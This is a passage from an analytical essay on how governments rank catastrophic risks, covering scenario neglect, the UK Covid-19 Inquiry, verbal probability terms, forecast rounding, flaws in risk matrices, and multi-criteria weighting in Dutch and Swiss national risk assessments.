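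Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. An official can apply this to scenarios by first asking for the probability of the broad class of event, then asking in how many of 100 such events the details would hold.

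### Branches that nobody misses

Detail makes a written scenario seem more likely, and people also tend to neglect scenarios that nobody has written. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this neglect in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The complete tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and those shown the complete tree assigned about 8 to "all other problems".

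Two further groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. Judging by the first group's answers, moving the missing causes into "all other problems" should have raised that branch to about 47 in one version and 61 in the other, but participants raised it to only 14 and 23. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. In another test, the researchers split one branch into two, and people gave the two parts a larger total than they had given the whole.

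A car is much simpler than a society, and everyone in the study knew something about cars, so people are unlikely to do better with catastrophes that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is a sensible precaution, but the experiment suggests that analysts will give it too little probability unless someone first searches for missing causes.

### The pandemic that fell between two scenarios

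British planning before Covid-19 shows the harm a missing scenario can do. According to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had only two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 version, pandemic influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, with no allowance for countermeasures. The other scenario, for a newly emerging disease, had 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The health department had modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. By June 2023 Covid-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK, over 1,000 times the figure for a new disease and roughly a quarter of the figure for influenza.

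The two scenarios left a gap in the plans as well as in the numbers. Officials assumed in the influenza scenario that nobody would stop the spread, so planners had little reason to prepare for mass testing and tracing. In the scenario for a new disease, basic contact tracing contained the outbreak, so a small system would do. Covid-19 spread on the scale of influenza and, unlike SARS, often infected people without causing symptoms, so Britain needed a much larger contact tracing system than either scenario had required.

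Hallett also found that officials had given too little thought to the side effects of a response. In April 2022 a government board acknowledged that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of lockdowns and similar measures, although lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Officials had also paid too little attention to people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health. The assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce the plan, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

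The missing scenario is easy to name in hindsight, but Hallett rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The SARS and MERS outbreaks had already shown that dangerous coronaviruses could infect people. As early as 2010, Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, was concerned that people might treat a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2013 the expert committee whose advice officials used for the new-disease scenario said that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak like SARS. Officials nevertheless put the scenario's death toll at 200.

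Officials already regarded pandemic influenza as a very grave risk, so pandemics ranked high enough, and a better likelihood score would not have helped much. But a good ranking of the broad danger led officials to focus on a narrow scenario for it.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which was responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff could not realistically have produced many pandemic scenarios. This is a serious objection, because each scenario takes expert time. But one scenario about a pandemic-scale disease other than influenza would have been enough to raise the question of what to do if there were no vaccine or antiviral drug and the disease spread before symptoms appeared.

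### A range of scenarios, and the practice in 2026

In its 2021 review, the Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended using several scenarios for each risk. It suggested "red teams", groups that attack a plan's assumptions, and "grim storytelling", in which decision-makers work through an unfolding crisis where every choice has a bad outcome. The Academy also wanted officials to set priorities mainly by impact and by the country's ability to cope, with less weight on likelihood.

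Hallett agreed. Her third recommendation was to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and to assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including ways to prevent an emergency and the combined effects of several risks. Giving likelihood less weight makes sense for planning, because a country may need a plan for an unlikely disaster. But it is a poor rule for dividing a budget, because ranking by impact alone would put an asteroid that destroys London above almost everything else in the register.

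Officials had begun to change the pandemic scenario before Hallett reported. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a page of the 2022 assessment, in which officials no longer assumed a particular route of transmission. According to the Cabinet Office, the public register that followed still described the main scenario as an influenza-like illness but listed other pathogens and routes as variations. By July 2026 the approach covered all five routes of transmission, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), and the government had held its largest ever pandemic exercise. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) adds separate worst cases for individual health hazards.

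The basic format has changed less. The Cabinet Office still describes one reasonable worst case for each risk, though the classified assessment may contain variations that the public cannot see. The government has also kept the system of lead departments, which Hallett wanted to abolish for the largest emergencies. The Academy says officials adopted many of its recommendations in the 2022 assessment, but Hallett found in 2024 that the government had not clearly explained how it would carry them out more fully.

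A pandemic scenario that doesn't specify a route of transmission is less likely to lead planners to prepare for the wrong disease, but it also loses some of the causal detail that makes a scenario useful. Masks, for example, can slow a respiratory infection but not one that mosquitoes carry. Planners need a few specific scenarios to find out which preparations work against several diseases and which work against only one. Writing three for each of the register's 87 standalone risks would mean 261 assessments, which might well be more than the responsible officials can produce. They could start with the handful of risks in the top impact band, where a missing scenario would do the most harm.

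## What is lost when likelihood and harm are put into words or bands?

Once officials have chosen a scenario, they usually give its likelihood and impact as a word, such as "unlikely", or as a band, such as 5–25%. Words and bands are easier to agree on than numbers, because an expert who estimates 6% and one who estimates 20% can accept the same band. But anyone who later sees only the band cannot tell a 6% estimate from a 20% one.

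### How readers understand "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the report and estimate the probability the IPCC meant by each term. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each term in the sentence.

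Without numbers in the text, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Their median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit and the same as their median for "unlikely". A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only slightly. When asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that "very unlikely" could mean, 7.5% of the people who had the table gave a range within the IPCC's definition, compared with 4.6% of those who didn't.

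Printing the numbers beside the words worked better. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%. But 17% is still well above the 10% limit these readers had just seen. The researchers had reversed some of the IPCC's sentences, which produced a few awkward double negatives, but answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

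This kind of error is especially bad for ranking catastrophes because most of them have low probabilities. A reader whose estimates drift towards 50% will overestimate nearly all of them and may also lose their order. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, 64% put at least some of the probability terms in the wrong order, as did 50% of those who saw the numbers. Budescu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people interpreted probability words differently depending on how severe the event was. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest one probability for a pandemic and another for a minor flood, which would make a ranking by likelihood words partly a ranking by harm.

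The problem also appears outside the United States. Budescu (2016) summarised for the IPCC a 2014 study he co-wrote, which had 25 samples from 24 countries. In every sample, the public read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again helped. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' and varied more.

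IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the 2014 results. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that one lead author thought the IPCC should consider them carefully. Another saw no reason for change, arguing that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms, since people who misread a word usually don't know it.

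Words and numerical ranges can both represent real disagreement among scientists, which a single number would hide, so such disagreement is not a reason to choose words over numbers. Budescu and colleagues recommended defining the event precisely, printing a range next to every term, and narrowing the range where the evidence allows. One event might then be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)".

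### What rounding costs a forecaster

A band loses no information if the experts who chose it could not have been more precise. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their co-authors tested whether forecasters can be more precise than a band. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project, part of a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

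The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the scores. With three equal bands, a forecast of 70% becomes 83.3%. The table shows how much this raised the error, on average across questions. "Superforecasters" are the 2% who performed best each year.

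| Bands | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, narrow at both ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven, equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, equal width | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, equal width | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The percentage increases in superforecasters' errors are very large partly because those errors were small to begin with, and a few questions raise the averages. Even so, the median increase with three bands was 55%, so three bands are too few. US intelligence agencies often use just three levels of confidence. Their public assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a guide to 14 probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments.

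Ordinary forecasters lost almost no accuracy when their forecasts were put into seven well-placed bands. The best forecasters lost far less accuracy with narrow bands near 0 and 100% than with equal bands. The British likelihood scale is sensibly designed in this respect, because it has three bands below 5%.

According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This is true of superforecasters, whose average error rose by 86% when the researchers rounded their forecasts in the lowest of the seven equal bands (0 to 14%). For forecasters as a whole, the average error rose by 3.4% and the median error fell slightly. Precision about rare events therefore helps only if the forecaster is skilled enough to provide it.

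These results have limited application to catastrophic risks. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can tell a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe within ten years from a 0.01% chance. The researchers also rounded the numbers afterwards rather than asking anyone to forecast in words, so they measured lost information, not how words might change an analyst's thinking.

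Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that researchers had rarely tested rigorously whether exact numbers bias analysts or decision-makers, as defenders of vague estimates often argue they could. Even if exact numbers do cause bias, an analyst can publish a band and keep the underlying number for anyone who later compares two risks.

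### When can a matrix agree with expected loss?

The British grid is a risk matrix. Many organisations colour the cells of their matrices green, yellow or red to show priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined mathematically how well such a grid can represent expected loss, defined here as probability multiplied by harm.

He set three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) paraphrases. "Weak consistency" requires every risk in a red cell to have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green one. "Consistent colouring" requires risks with the same expected loss to have the same colour as far as possible. "Betweenness" requires that a small change in likelihood or impact never move a risk straight from green to red.

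These modest conditions rule out many grids. For example, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Expected loss rises along the edge, so a green risk just beside its high end would have a larger expected loss than a red risk just beside its low end. A cell in the lowest likelihood band also cannot be red if that band starts at zero, because the cell would include events with practically no chance of happening, whose expected loss would be smaller than that of some green risks.

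This second result is awkward for catastrophic risks. Suppose a planner combines the lowest British likelihood band, under 0.2%, with an open-ended impact band for more than 100,000 deaths. The resulting cell cannot be red, for the reason just given. It cannot be green, because it includes a 0.1% chance of human extinction, which has an expected loss of about eight million deaths, far more than many red risks. So it has to be yellow, and the planner learns only that the risk could be trivial or the worst on the grid.

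Many published matrices do not even meet the basic conditions. The oil industry magazine JPT describes a review in which most of the papers examined had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Correct colouring would not solve the whole problem, because a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, according to a summary of Cox's argument by Talbot (2018), who works in risk management. Many other pairs get the same rating even though one hazard is much larger than the other, a fault known as range compression.

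### Worse than tossing a coin

Cox showed that a matrix can also do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that the more likely risks tend to be less harmful.

In an invented example, a grid has two likelihood bands, divided at 50%, and two impact bands, divided at 50 deaths. A risk is green if both its values are in the lower band, yellow if one is in the upper band, and red if both are. For every risk on the list, the likelihood in percentage points and the number of deaths add up to 75. A risk with a 40% likelihood and 35 deaths is green and has an expected loss of 14 deaths, while one with a 65% likelihood and 10 deaths is yellow and has an expected loss of 6.5. All the green risks on the list have expected losses of at least 12.5 deaths, and all the yellow ones fall below that. Giving priority to yellow risks over green ones would therefore be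 wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

Some negative correlations have a less drastic effect, and this example requires the risks to lie in particular places. But Eight to Late (2009) notes that negative correlations are common, because many lists mix frequent minor events with rare severe ones. A national risk register is such a list, so its compilers cannot assume that a matrix is better than nothing.

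### Three risks on one grid

People often rank the risks in a matrix by multiplying each risk's likelihood and impact scores. The next example, also invented, uses the British likelihood bands and impact bands 1 to 5, which start at 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Band 5 has no upper limit.

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 1,200 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 72 |
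| Q | 0.9% | 900,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 8,100 |
| R | 0.9% | 800 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | 7.2 million |

The score puts P first, although Q's expected loss is more than 100 times P's and R's is 100,000 times P's. Q and R share a cell even though R would kill about a tenth of humanity. The British register's scale of deaths would make the first error worse, because P and Q would both score 5 for impact, giving P an overall score of 20 and Q only 10.

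One cause is multiplying the likelihood score by the harm score. These scales are roughly logarithmic, so each extra point means that the likelihood or the harm is several times larger. Multiplying logarithms has no useful meaning here, and it favours risks with two middling scores. A risk that scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for harm gets 9, while one that scores 1 and 5 gets only 5. This puts rare, extreme risks at a disadvantage, although a ranking of catastrophes is supposed to find them.

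Adding the scores is more sensible, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)

But P then scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Q scores 2 + 5 = 7, so they tie. Part of the remaining error arises because a step in impact multiplies the harm by ten, while a step in likelihood multiplies the probability by only about five. Q is two steps above P in impact, a factor of 100, and two steps below it in likelihood, a factor of about 25, so going by the bands, Q's expected harm is about four times P's. An analyst could correct for this by giving each impact step about 1.4 times the weight of a likelihood step.

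The true ratio is more than 100 because P lies near the bottom of both its bands, while Q's likelihood of 0.9% is close to the 1% upper boundary and its harm of 900,000 is far above the 100,000 at which its impact band starts. No rule for combining scores can recover where a risk lies within its bands. In a closed cell, where likelihood can vary by a factor of five and harm by a factor of ten, expected losses can differ by a factor of up to 50. The gap can be far wider in the top impact band, where R's expected loss is almost 900 times Q's.

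The open band matters most for catastrophes because a very large share of their expected loss can come from the most extreme outcomes. Hardly anything on a list of road accidents and factory fires would reach the top band, and a planner might never notice that it has no upper limit, but it could contain most of the entries on a list of pandemics, nuclear wars and AI takeovers. Four more bands in powers of ten would cover the whole human population. R would then score 8 for impact and top the list whether the planner multiplied or added the scores, although multiplication would still rank P above Q.

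### How people read matrices

Many people who use risk matrices don't claim to measure expected loss with them. Talbot says matrices help to keep a workshop on track, make priorities more consistent and present complex information concisely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that people also praise them as a tool for cases with little or no data. In another article, Talbot argues that critics study the matrix in isolation from the information people put into it, and so miss how it performs in practice. This is a fair objection, because a good discussion can correct an implausible score before anyone acts on it. But a good workshop doesn't show that matrices improve decisions, and Cox noted in 2008 that little rigorous research had checked whether they do.

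Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two randomised online experiments for *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), with a total of 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks on a grid modelled on the National Risk Register. They first answered simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, and then 18 harder ones, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced more.

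In the first experiment, people did well on the simple questions. On the harder ones, those with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18, against 7.2 for those who had read a short paragraph instead, a difference that was not statistically significant. People given a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right scored slightly but significantly higher than those given the paragraph.

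In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. Participants with the 1 to 5 labels averaged 7.6 correct answers, and those with the 1 to 625 labels averaged 10.4. The advantage remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis. On a combined score for easy and hard questions, participants in this experiment also did better with either kind of matrix than with text.

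The labels from 1 to 5 on the British register therefore make the grid harder to understand, and changing them would have few drawbacks. Steeper labels would also make multiplication less misleading. If the impact labels in the invented example were 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with Sutherland and colleagues' labels for likelihood, P would score 125 × 100 = 12,500 and Q would score 5 × 10,000 = 50,000. Q's score would be four times P's, as the bands support, but Q would still tie with R.

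Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the harder questions wrong. The participants were members of the public comparing one or two dots, while an emergency planner may have several dozen to compare and far more practice. In the first experiment, the format made no significant difference among participants who had used matrices before, though this group may have been too small to show one.

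Colour may also distort decisions. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, describes later studies, then still under review, in which people preferred to move a risk across a colour boundary. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. An official with a limited budget might therefore fund a small improvement that turns a cell from red to yellow instead of a larger one that leaves it red. The centre recommends avoiding colour when the purpose is to inform rather than persuade.

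### What a matrix can decide

A planner can check which cells a grid can rank by calculating the smallest and largest expected loss possible in each. In the invented example, P's cell runs from 50 deaths (5% of 1,000) to 2,500 (25% of 10,000). Q's cell starts at 200 (0.2% of 100,000) and has no upper limit. The two ranges overlap, so the bands alone cannot show which risk is larger. Of the other 24 cells on that grid, 11 can only contain risks smaller than those in Q's cell. For the remaining 13, the order depends on the exact likelihoods and death tolls, which the grid does not record.

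The same calculation gives a safe rule for screening, the task matrices suit best. A planner can set a risk aside if the largest expected loss in its cell is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the planner could set aside a risk with a likelihood of 1–5% and an impact of 100–1,000 deaths, because its expected loss cannot exceed 50 deaths. The planner could not set aside a risk whose impact band has no upper limit, however low its likelihood band. Such risks need actual estimates of probability and harm, with the uncertainty stated, before anyone ranks them.

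A matrix is also a reasonable way to display such estimates if the numbers appear beside the dots. But it is not a basis for dividing a budget between risks whose cells overlap, let alone risks in the same cell. For example, pandemics and water infrastructure failure share a cell on the 2026 British grid. A minister can reasonably conclude that both deserve a detailed assessment, but not that they are equally large or that either should get the next £100 million.

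## Can deaths, economic loss and political harm be put on one scale?

Even with good estimates of likelihood and harm, a planner has to weigh deaths against lost wealth and damaged institutions. The British register does this with an unpublished rule. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) methods score options on several criteria and combine the scores using explicit rules, which anyone can check and dispute.

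### Building a common scale

The analyst first chooses criteria that cover every harm that matters without counting any harm twice. If "deaths" and "closed hospitals" are both criteria, a death caused by a hospital closing may count under both.

Each criterion then needs a value function, which converts the amount of harm into a score, usually from 0 to 100. The analyst fixes the two ends first, for example 0 for no deaths and 100 for 100,000 deaths. To fill in the middle, the analyst can ask officials how many deaths would be half as bad as 100,000. An official who thinks every death counts equally will say 50,000, which makes the function a straight line. An official who says 20,000 thinks the first 20,000 deaths are as bad as the next 80,000, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens.

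Damage to institutions has no natural unit, so the analyst describes levels of damage in words and gives each a score, such as 20 for a postponed election and 100 for a permanent dictatorship. The scores must form an interval scale, meaning that a move from 20 to 40 is as bad as a move from 60 to 80.

Each criterion then needs a weight. Whether deaths matter more than money depends on how many deaths and how much money, so a swing weight reflects how much it matters to move from the bottom to the top of a criterion's range. To set the weights, an official imagines a country with no harm on any criterion and decides which single move from 0 to 100 would be the worst. Suppose the official chooses deaths, which then gets 100 points, and judges the full swing on the economy to be 60% as bad and the full swing on institutions 40% as bad. Dividing 100, 60 and 40 by their total gives weights of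 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The total harm V is the sum of each weight multiplied by the value on that criterion:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In an invented example, a planner compares three catastrophes using these weights and a second set from a colleague who cares most about institutions.

| Catastrophe | Deaths | Economy | Institutions | V with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | V with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
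| Pandemic | 90 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 44 |
| Cyber collapse | 20 | 90 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| Authoritarian takeover | 10 | 30 | 100 | 34 | 68 |

The order reverses completely, although the planner and the colleague agree about what each catastrophe would do. More research on viruses or computer networks won't settle their disagreement, because it is about values.

The last step is to test whether the ranking changes with the weights. If the planner raises the weight on institutions and keeps the other two in the ratio 5 to 3, the takeover ranks above the pandemic once institutions have more than about 45% of the total weight. The two colleagues can then discuss whether institutions deserve more or less than 45%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact weight. With more criteria, a computer can try thousands of sets of weights.

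### When adding is legitimate

Values can be added across criteria only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever happens on the others. For example, if an official considers a loss of £50 billion as bad as 10,000 deaths, that has to be true both in a country with working institutions and in one that has lost them. This independence condition concerns preferences rather than statistics, so an analyst can still add the values for deaths and economic losses even though the two often rise together in a pandemic.

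The condition is stricter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides between no harm and the ruin of both the economy and the country's institutions. In a second gamble, the toss decides whether the economy or the institutions are ruined. With the first set of weights, the expected value of V is 25 in both gambles, because each criterion has the same 50% chance of reaching 100. But many people would prefer the second gamble, since a working government could rebuild the economy, or a working economy could help people restore their government. A simple sum is unsuitable for anyone with that preference.

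This problem is especially serious for catastrophes, which can simultaneously destroy several things a society needs for recovery. An analyst can deal with it by adding a term that grows when two kinds of damage occur together, or by replacing the two criteria with one, such as "ability to recover".

### Why likelihood is not another criterion

Treating likelihood as one more criterion, with its own weight, can rank an impossible event above a possible one. Suppose likelihood has a weight of 0.4 and harm 0.6. An asteroid strike that astronomers have ruled out for the coming century would score 0 for likelihood and 100 for harm, for a total of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60. A pandemic with a 10% likelihood and a harm score of 70 would total 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 70 = 46.

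Multiplying the harm value by the probability gives the asteroid 0 and the pandemic 7. This works only if a harm value of 0 means no harm. If the deaths scale started at 1,000 deaths, an event that killed 1,000 people would add nothing to the score, however likely it was. Adding scores on logarithmic scales avoids the problem with adding a likelihood criterion, because an extremely unlikely event gets a very low score.

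The most harmful catastrophe may therefore not be the largest risk. If we assign invented ten-year probabilities of 5% to the pandemic, 10% to the cyber collapse and 2% to the takeover, the first set of weights gives them risk scores of 3.5, 4.7 and about 0.7, which moves the cyber collapse to the top.

### Changing the top of a scale

Weights also have to change whenever the top of a scale changes. Suppose the value function for deaths in the invented example is a straight line that reaches 100 at 100,000 deaths, so that the pandemic kills 90,000 people, the cyber collapse 20,000 and the takeover 10,000. If a planner extends the scale to one million deaths to include worse pandemics, the three values fall from 90, 20 and 10 to 9, 2 and 1.

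If the planner keeps the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pandemic drops to 29.5, level with the takeover, and the cyber collapse leads with 38. The ranking changes only because the scale for deaths has changed. The swing on deaths is now ten times as large, so the planner should give it 1,000 points, against 60 and 40 for the other two. The new weights, about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04, restore the original order.

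For the same reason, planners should be wary of scales that merely give the top levels of different harms the same label, as the survey by Saeri and colleagues does with a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in.

### The Dutch rule for combining harms

In 2007 the Dutch government adopted a national security strategy that used MCDA to compare threats. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen et al., 2012) sets out the method for the experts and officials who had to apply it. The government derived ten criteria from five "vital interests". Experts rated each scenario from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on each criterion, with a lower and an upper limit to show doubt or disagreement.

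For deaths, the scale ran from A (fewer than ten) to E (more than 10,000) in tenfold steps. Political harm needed other measures, so experts judged damage to the country's international position by the number and seriousness of signs such as expelled diplomats, boycotts and cancelled state visits. Experts did not score the side effects of the government's own response, such as an evacuation, unless the scenario included them. The score for a Dutch pandemic scenario that did not mention a lockdown could therefore leave out most of the harm a lockdown would cause.

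The analysts had to give the labels numbers to add them up. In the standard calculation, each label was worth three times the one below, so an E counted as much as three Ds or 81 As. They also tested equal steps between labels and a rule that made each label worth ten times the one below. In an invented comparison, a takeover gets an E for damage to democracy and an A on the other nine criteria, while a power failure gets a D on four criteria and an A on the other six.

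| Numbers for A, B, C, D, E | Takeover | Power failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | 22 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 90 | 114 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10,009 | 4,006 |

The power failure ranks first under the standard rule, but the takeover ranks first when each label is worth ten times the one below it. Under this tenfold rule, one E outweighs nine Ds. Van der Horst and colleagues pointed out that the tenfold rule draws attention to scenarios with a catastrophic score, while equal steps draw attention to those that score fairly high on many criteria.

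The standard rule also gives surprisingly little extra weight to larger death tolls. A disaster that kills 20,000 people gets an E and one that kills 2,000 gets a D, so the first counts as only three times as bad although it kills ten times as many. If officials multiplied these values by probability, they would rank a disaster that killed 2,000 people well above one that killed 20,000 but was a tenth as likely, even though the expected deaths are the same. Some people may want to give large disasters less than proportional weight, but anyone who ranks catastrophes this way should defend that choice openly.

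### Whose weights?

The standard calculation gave all ten criteria equal weight, so the influence of each vital interest depended on how many criteria officials had created for it. Analysts therefore also tested giving the five interests equal weight.

| Vital interest | Criteria | Weight if criteria are equal | Weight if interests are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | loss of territory; international position | 20% | 20% |
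| Physical security | deaths; serious injury and chronic illness; lack of basic necessities | 30% | 20% |
| Economic security | costs and damage to the economy | 10% | 20% |
| Ecological security | long-term damage to nature | 10% | 20% |
| Social and political stability | disruption of daily life; damage to democracy; fear and unrest | 30% | 20% |

Moving from the first scheme to the second doubles the weight of the economy and cuts the weight of deaths from 10% to under 7%. Neither scheme comes from swing weighting. Equal weights would be correct swing weights only if the worst level of every criterion were equally bad, which would make a death toll in class E as bad as catastrophic damage to nature.

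The analysts also had four profiles with unequal weights, originally meant to reflect the range of values in Dutch society. In a RAND Europe study, *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, Willis, Potoglou and colleagues (2012) examined whether the profiles were valid and how to develop weights that would represent the Dutch population. The study is in the report series of the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. According to Van der Horst and colleagues, WODC research could not confirm the profiles' validity. The analysts kept the profiles only to test whether the ranking changed. That is a reasonable use, since even weights that nobody holds can show that a ranking is sensitive to the choice of weights. But officials could not use the profiles to claim that the public shared their priorities.

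### Why the Dutch kept impact and likelihood apart

The analysts plotted total impact and likelihood on a diagram with logarithmic axes instead of multiplying them. Van der Horst and colleagues argued that a single number would suggest too much precision and hide the two separate dimensions, and that people do not always give impact and likelihood equal importance. The quality of the evidence also differed between accidents and attacks. Accidents had numerical probability classes, such as 0.5–5% over five years. Attacks had verbal classes, ranging from scenarios that experts considered inconceivable to those with concrete signs that they would happen, and these cannot be multiplied by an impact score.

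Officials could then prioritize scenarios that were high on both axes, those with catastrophic impact, or those where extra spending would help most. They could also consider political motives. This left the final decision to politicians, but a minister could use the guidance to justify putting almost any serious risk first.

Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment*, called this a "half-hearted" use of the definition of risk as probability times effect. He acknowledged that the Dutch method was thorough but criticised its rigid way of combining impacts, mixture of methods for estimating likelihood, forced comparison of very different scenarios and unclear rules for which risks were acceptable. He thought stakeholders had too little part in it and that an assessment run by experts could pre-empt decisions that belonged to politicians. He recommended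 outside review of the main components.

Testing other weights and other numerical values for the labels partly addresses the complaint about rigidity, but not the one about experts, who still chose the criteria and the weights to be tested. Vlek's objection to comparing very different scenarios is harder to accept in full, because a government with one budget makes such comparisons with or without a method. His objection is more convincing as a warning against trusting small differences in the totals.

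### The Dutch assessment today

The Dutch have since added a sixth interest, the international legal order. In the 2019 *National Risk Assessment*, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV) counted an event as potentially disruptive if it seriously affected at least one of the six. This rule applies a threshold instead of summing the effects, which suits political harm well because an almost bloodless takeover would qualify through its damage to democracy alone.

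The latest full assessment is the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022) by the ANV, a network that includes the national public health institute, research organisations and both intelligence services. It places the risks on a matrix and then discusses them by likelihood, by impact and by the two combined, so readers still see them ordered in several ways. The government later told parliament about a trend analysis in which the network saw a shift in four areas since the 2022 assessment. *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), a summary by the regional safety authority Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord, reports that most threats had grown. In June 2026 the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed that the 2022 assessment and the security strategy based on it remain the government-wide framework.

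### Converting harm into francs

Switzerland uses money as the common scale. In its 2020 national risk analysis of 44 hazards, the Federal Office for Civil Protection assessed damage with 12 indicators, including deaths, injuries, people in need of support, damaged ecosystems, financial losses, interrupted supplies, damage to cultural property and lost confidence in the state. Officials gave each unit of damage a price in francs, meant to reflect what society would pay to prevent one more unit, and added up the results. For harms without a natural unit, such as lost confidence, they described levels of severity in words and gave each level a value in francs.

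Monetary values for deaths often come from surveys. To estimate the value of a life, an injury and an evacuation, Bockarjova, Rietveld and Verhoef (2009), in *First results immaterial damage valuation*, surveyed about 530 people online in Dutch regions exposed to flooding. Studies of this kind infer the value of a life from what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, rather than asking for it directly. In an invented example, each of 100,000 people would pay €50 for a flood defence that cut their own chance of drowning by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €5 million to prevent one expected death, so the "value of a statistical life" is €5 million.

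Money is convenient because it lets a government compare the damage prevented with the cost of preventing it, which a score from 0 to 100 does not allow. Putting a price on each harm also gives it a weight. If a planner prices a death at 5 million francs, again an invented price, the planner has decided that 1,000 deaths are as bad as 5 billion francs of economic damage. Stating this judgment openly is an advantage over the British score.

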